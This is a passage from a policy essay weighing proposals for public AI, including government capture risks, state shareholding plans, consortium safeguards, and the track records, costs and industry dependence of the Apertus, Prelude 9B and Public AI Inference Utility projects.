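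The case shows that a government will use its money to influence what models say, but not that any company made its model less truthful. A private supplier can refuse the contract and keep its other customers, while a public lab that gets most of its budget from one government could not refuse so easily. Officials could also pressure the lab in private budget talks, without publishing an order.

A government might also use a public lab to watch its citizens, through the accounts and abuse checks that a dangerous hosted model needs. People tell chatbots about their health, legal troubles and politics, so the records would be useful to an intelligence service. Private labs keep such records too, and governments can demand them, but a company can contest the demand in court, whereas a public host might be part of the government making it. The Airbus design would keep the records in each country's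 own data centres, which protects users from foreign governments but not from their own.

Public ownership can also weaken regulation. Tan and colleagues suggest that each country could have an AI utility commission and might give its own lab cheap power, faster permits and preferential access to public data. The government would then regulate a lab whose failure would embarrass it. Officials might overlook a safety problem at the public lab that they would punish in a private company, or write rules that mainly hurt the public lab's competitors.

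### Government shares and public control

In 2026 several American proposals would have made the government a part-owner of private AI companies. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April, and Anthropic has suggested a national fund that could buy AI-related assets, according to The Washington Times (2026). In early June Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the largest AI companies in a *New York Times* essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Within days Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). The terms of a deal with OpenAI were not final, according to Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026). By July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested giving the government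 5 per cent of each leading company, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

A 5 per cent stake would give the public some of the profits but little say over the companies. The bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would give the public real voting power through a one-time tax on the companies, paid in shares. A seven-member commission would vote those shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would provide some public accountability, but through the same politicians who could be tempted to misuse it. The companies would still decide whom to serve and at what price unless the commission intervened.

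The payments would also give voters a stake in the companies' growth. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, a 5 per cent dividend would distribute $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 a person. A safety rule that cut the companies' value by 10 per cent would reduce the fund by $700 billion and each person's payments by about $100 a year, so a government that proposed the rule would be asking voters to accept less money.

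Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that a government that owns part of AI companies has reason to weaken regulation and suppress competition, so they prefer a public option. They cite Norway, where they believe dependence on the oil companies in the national fund has held back climate policy. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes similar questions about regulatory conflict.

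The Public AI Network's alternatives to public shareholding reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it. Its proposed taxes on data centres' energy or on AI use would also raise more money as the industry grew, and a public lab would give its government a product to protect. Shareholding also has a safety advantage that the Network overlooks. A commission that owned half of every leading American lab would gain little when one beat another, so it could tell them all to slow down together. It would still have to worry about foreign labs and the owners of the other half.

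### Would the network's safeguards hold?

A charter is useful if someone outside the lab can enforce it. A ministry that writes a charter by itself can usually rewrite it, and Hadshar and Davidson make this complaint about checks that depend on policy. Forethought's draft treaty is stricter. It requires a two-thirds vote to change the limits on a model's principles, and those limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to one country or person. A public lab could copy this and let users or a member government sue it for breaking the rules.

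Brundage would leave some decisions to citizens' assemblies, because their members are chosen at random and have no company or ministry to defend. An assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk to accept, such as whether the next advance justifies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. It could not detect a secret change to a model, and a government could easily ignore it if its decisions were only advisory. To restrain a government, it would need binding power over particular decisions, its own technical advisers and a budget that ministers could not cut in response.

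Sharing control among several national bodies is the network's best protection. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, notes that each member of CERN has one vote on its council, which prevents any one state from controlling the laboratory, and that CERN's status as an intergovernmental body protects it from political pressure better than a national lab. Tan and colleagues advise starting with four labs. Suppose each of four governments has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting to abuse the consortium, and three votes are enough to do so. The chance that at least three want to is

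4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a lab under one government. Real governments influence each other and often face the same crises, so the true benefit would be smaller.

The same design is weaker at the national level. Because each country would run its own version of the model, a government could change the answers its citizens received without a vote of the other member countries. If each of the four governments again has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to do this, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. Rotating the members of each national commission, as Tan and colleagues suggest, would help only if the government did not choose all their successors.

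Outsiders could catch some of this tampering. Anyone could ask each national version the same political questions every month and publish the differences, and open weights would allow closer inspection. Users could also switch to a private service, unless the government had driven private services out with subsidies and favourable rules. The consortium could require each member to publish its changes to the shared model, and withhold new versions from any member that refused. CERN's council took a comparable step in March 2022, when it suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine. But a suspended member of an AI consortium would still have the weights already on its servers.

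## What existing public AI projects show about capacity and dependence on industry

Safeguards against capture matter only if a public lab can build something that people use. By December 2026, public institutions in several countries had trained their own language models, and a nonprofit that Joshua Tan founded was hosting some of them. None of these projects is a frontier lab, but they are the most direct evidence of whether public bodies can manage AI development and how much they rely on industry to do it.

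### Apertus, a national model

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it in September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), they trained it on Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano. Much of the public support comes as time on that machine. Lavrovsky (2026), who leads the Apertus user community, said in a presentation that the wider Swiss AI Initiative had received computing grants of at least 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The model is fully open, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, and its licence allows commercial use.

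Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus, mainly for a migration office that handles personal papers in several languages. The Basel news site Bajour runs the model locally to prepare political news, according to Xu and colleagues. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for a version of SEA-LION because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on. Ticino and AI Singapore cared more about privacy or traceable data than about having the strongest model, which suggests that demand is real but fairly narrow.

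The Zurich agency Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026. Its main concern was that the model's answers too often went beyond what the sources supported. Lavrovsky says the team never meant Apertus to rival ChatGPT and sees it as a foundation for others to adapt. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

Apertus's four million downloads average about 330,000 a month. That is roughly 11 times the figure Tan and colleagues gave for the fully open OLMo model in late May 2025, and one-eighteenth of their figure for Meta's Llama. Those counts are dated, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. It probably favors Apertus, because the Apertus total seems to cover every version, while the older counts covered single models. None of these figures measures users, because one automated system can download the same weights many times.

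### Prelude 9B, a European base model

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of universities and companies, co-funded by the European Union and led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague. Its budget is about 860 million Czech koruna, or roughly €35 million, mostly from grants, according to Sedlák's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*. According to Cornelißen's *Prelude 9B* (2026), the consortium released its first model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026, so the model has no record of use yet.

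As OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes, the developers trained the model on 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Bologna. They used about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The text covers 35 languages, although English, computer code and mathematics make up 80 per cent of it. A year earlier, OpenEuroLLM (2025) had announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU hours on four European supercomputers. That is enough to run 1,024 chips for

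10,000,000 / (1,024 × 24) ≈ 407 days

European public bodies can therefore supply the computing for a model of this size, but they may struggle with larger ones. OpenEuroLLM (2026) said in March that the project would need more computing than the grant provided, and it plans to follow its first model with a larger one.

OpenEuroLLM has published more than most developers do, including code, training logs, intermediate versions and most of the data. The data from the last phase of training will follow. But Prelude is a base model, so it continues text and has not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. The consortium warns people not to use it as a chatbot without further training and safety work. Stronger open models already exist, so the added risk of misuse is small. Still, a publicly funded project has for now left the safety work to whoever adapts its model, though it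 promises a chat version within weeks.

### The Public AI Inference Utility

Neither project was set up to answer the public's questions around the clock. The Public AI Inference Utility, which launched on the same day as Apertus, tries to provide that service. It trains no models itself, but offers a chat website and developer access to models from public institutions in countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Spain.

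Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) says that donated computing and advertising subsidies pay for free access. The team also plans paid tiers and hopes that governments will eventually provide stable funding. Metagov lists grants to the team from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. Public computing centres in Switzerland, Germany and Australia have lent machines, as have commercial hosts. Companies and charities therefore pay much of the cost of running these models, which taxpayers paid to train.

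Public AI counted more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. CUDO Compute, one of the commercial hosts, reported more than 20,000 users within weeks and 1,000 simultaneous sessions on a single server in Norway in *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives*. In June 2026, Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues reported "thousands of active users daily" in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*. Public AI's home page gives no current total. These figures don't show whether use has grown since the launch, because weekly and daily counts are hard to compare.

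The running costs are clearer. To host Apertus in Zurich, the team planned to use three servers with eight chips each for three months, at a cost of about $124,000 in credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) gives a target of 2,500 simultaneous users, which works out at about $16.50 a month for each. At the same rate, a service with a million simultaneous users would cost about $200 million a year. A larger service would probably use its chips more efficiently, but a stronger model would cost more to run.

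### How the budgets compare

Frontier labs seldom publish what they spend, so a comparison must use rough substitutes. SpaceX, which owns the frontier lab xAI, used up $9 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI to ROI (2026). That figure includes rockets and satellites as well as AI.

| What the money pays for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting Apertus in Zurich for three months | $124,000 | Public AI |
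| Computing for the proposed consortium's first product | $150,000 | Tan and colleagues |
| One national public model | $30 million | Tan and colleagues |
| The whole OpenEuroLLM project | about €35 million | Sedlák |
| One public data centre | $500 million | Tan and colleagues |
| One leading frontier model, 2025 figure | $2 billion | Tan and colleagues |
| Cash SpaceX used up in three months | $9 billion | AI to ROI |

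Revenue also shows the gap. In May 2026, Evans (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's annualized revenue would soon reach $45 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $30 million in about six hours.

These figures support the network's claim that countries acting alone cannot reach the frontier. A consortium of four governments that each gave up a $500 million data centre could pay for one leading model at 2025 prices, but it would have no money left for the model's successor.

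### Can public projects hire the people they need?

A shortage of staff may limit public AI more than a shortage of money. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked in government laboratories and in industry, argued this in October 2024 in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He was responding to a paper by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, not to the Public AI Network. That paper called for the American government to build its own AI, from chips and data centres to finished applications.

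Lockwood thinks such plans wrongly assume that higher pay would solve the hiring problem. He says government would have to pay some engineers more than the president earns, and they might still leave because ambitious people dislike slow decisions and managers who cannot fire a poor colleague. He adds that a budget dispute in Congress could leave a data centre idle for weeks, which no private owner would tolerate.

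Lockwood also accuses the Vanderbilt paper of ignoring partnerships that already work. The US Department of Energy pays for the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs the laboratory, and technology companies build the machines. Lockwood sees no reason to bring all of this inside government. He says he is no expert in AI or policy, and much of his post consists of irritated marginal notes.

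The recent projects are a partial answer to Lockwood's critique. He doubted that a leading government supercomputer could train a model with a trillion weights to completion. Alps has finished training a model with 70 billion weights, and Leonardo has finished one with 9 billion. That is an achievement for public machines, but the larger model is only about one-fourteenth of the size he had in mind.

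His point about staff has held up better. Amazon engineers supplied much of the utility's early design, including configuration files that the team adapted "almost verbatim", and worked late nights during the launch. More than 40 volunteers also helped. A small nonprofit did well to attract this help, but it could not count on the help continuing for years. The network's consortium would have more freedom over pay than a ministry, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge the gap in talent and pay as a barrier.

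Lockwood's complaint about partnerships hardly applies to the network. The Airbus proposal would include companies such as Mistral, and the utility already works with several companies. Oak Ridge's arrangement might even suit the consortium, because it allows public ownership without making the staff civil servants.

### The network's warnings about public projects

Tan and colleagues describe national models from Sweden, Singapore and Spain as part of a fragmented set of public models "that are not actually being used". They blame bureaucracy, fear of lawsuits and a shortage of people who can turn a model into a product. They expect little more from research consortia, and name OpenEuroLLM among those likely to follow many research agendas at once. Apertus has since done somewhat better than they suggest, though in specialised jobs. Prelude so far fits their criticism, since it's a research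 tool, not yet a product.

State backing for a private company does not guarantee customers either. In July 2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the market in France, its home country.

The proposal gives different causes for the failures it cites. Tan and colleagues say politics overrode commercial sense at Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt. But they attribute delays at the ITER fusion reactor to unsteady political and financial support, and describe Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, in similar terms.

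The proposed safeguards against one kind of failure can make another more likely. The shutdown after missed milestones would protect taxpayers from another Gaia-X, but engineers and customers may hesitate to commit to a project that governments already have a plan to close. Banning permanent national quotas would let the consortium give work to the best team, but it would also weaken each government's reason to keep paying, whereas Airbus gave its member countries a visible share of the work. Tan and colleagues recognise both dangers but do not explain how to balance them.

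Starting with a small team and existing models is the most convincing safeguard, because it limits the loss if the idea fails. The Inference Utility has come close to testing this approach. A small team built a working service and attracted users with computing worth roughly what the proposal allows for a first product. But a shutdown rule needs a target set in advance. Without one, supporters and critics could disagree about whether 15,000 users in a week is a success.

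Tan and colleagues answer the general charge that public projects are inefficient by citing GPS, the internet, CERN and the Hubble Space Telescope. Lockwood makes a good counterargument that governments innovate best where companies see no profit. Hubble did not have to compete with private telescopes that improved every few months. These successes are therefore better precedents for public goods that the market neglects, such as models for languages with few speakers, than for a chatbot that must win customers from ChatGPT.

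### Dependence on Amazon and Intel

Industry can capture a public investment by buying the company that benefited from it. The Finnish firm Silo AI used Finnish and EU supercomputers before AMD, an American chipmaker, agreed to buy it for $665 million in 2024. Tan and colleagues cite the sale as a warning about subsidizing private champions. A nonprofit is harder to buy, but it can still come to depend on its suppliers.

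Amazon supplied chips for the Zurich service, and its cloud also handles user accounts, storage and databases. The filter that blocks prohibited topics is an Amazon product too. Public AI advertises that everything in its service is open source, but outsiders cannot inspect the filter's code as they can inspect Apertus. Because Public AI promises public accountability, this is a more serious weakness than renting servers. At the end of November 2025 the team began adding Intel-supported machines, which also ran in Amazon's cloud.

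The companies have commercial reasons to help. Jourdan and colleagues, who include Tan and staff from Amazon and Intel, say that organisations want to try a new model before they commit to hosting it themselves, and mention Amazon's paid hosting service as a place to do so. The free public service can thus bring Amazon customers. The $124,000 in credits paid for three servers for three months, and a single customer renting one server for nine months at the same price would pay Amazon as much. Tan and colleagues complain that the cost of running open models concentrates market power in the large cloud companies, but their own utility could add to that concentration if its users move to Amazon's paid service.

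There is no sign that Amazon or Intel has influenced which models the utility offers or what those models may output. The utility has several hosts and uses widely available open software, which should make it easier to leave any one host. Public AI's team showed that it could redirect users when it moved most traffic to Zurich for a week so that the Apertus team could demonstrate the model at an Amazon event. Public AI could settle much of the question of its dependence on industry by publishing each host's share of traffic and testing whether the service keeps running without Amazon.

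Charging users is another way to reduce dependence on donors. Nathan Schneider, who co-leads Metagov, helped to start a separate Inference Cooperative in 2026. Schneider (2026) argues in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* that inference suits a cooperative because its cost rises with use and it needs little capital at the start. Members of the Inference Cooperative pay at least $5 a month and receive $15 of credit and a vote. If everyone used their full credit, the cooperative would need one member paying $25 to cover each member paying $5, so it relies on some members paying more or leaving credit unused. It expects to change its prices as use grows. The cooperative still buys computing from outside providers, but it can switch providers.

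### Who controls what public money builds?

Government funding would make the utility less dependent on some of its donors, but it wouldn't necessarily give the public control. Cominassi and Bani made this argument in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* in November 2026. They distinguish who pays for a project from who controls it and who decides its purpose. A taxpayer-funded model can still be closed to inspection, and its builders can shape it to suit themselves. They cite Spain's ALIA models, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on a public machine, as an example of what public money can build. They want European voters to settle who controls such projects and who decides their purpose, starting with the French and Italian elections of 2027.

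Their distinction exposes a gap in all three projects. Apertus and Prelude are open to inspection, but researchers decide what to build, and a citizen who disagrees has no direct way to change those plans. The utility promises to publish information about its funding and choice of models, and invites communities to help write the standing instructions that its models follow. That gives users some influence, though less than the cooperative's vote does. It still falls short of the network's definition, which gives the public ultimate control.

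### How good is the evidence?

Most of the favourable figures come from people with a stake in them. Amazon, Intel and the utility's founder co-wrote the account of the utility's daily traffic, and CUDO Compute sells the kind of server it praises. Apertus's own community lead supplied the count of its deployments. Swissinfo, the main outside check, found disappointed users as well as satisfied ones.

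All three projects are also still running, so they are little evidence of how often public AI projects fail. They do prove that public institutions can train and host modest open models, since one working example is enough. None of them has attempted a frontier model or faced a budget crisis. The next few years would be more informative if projects regularly published figures on active users, cost per answer and staff departures, which would be easy for those that already publish their training logs.
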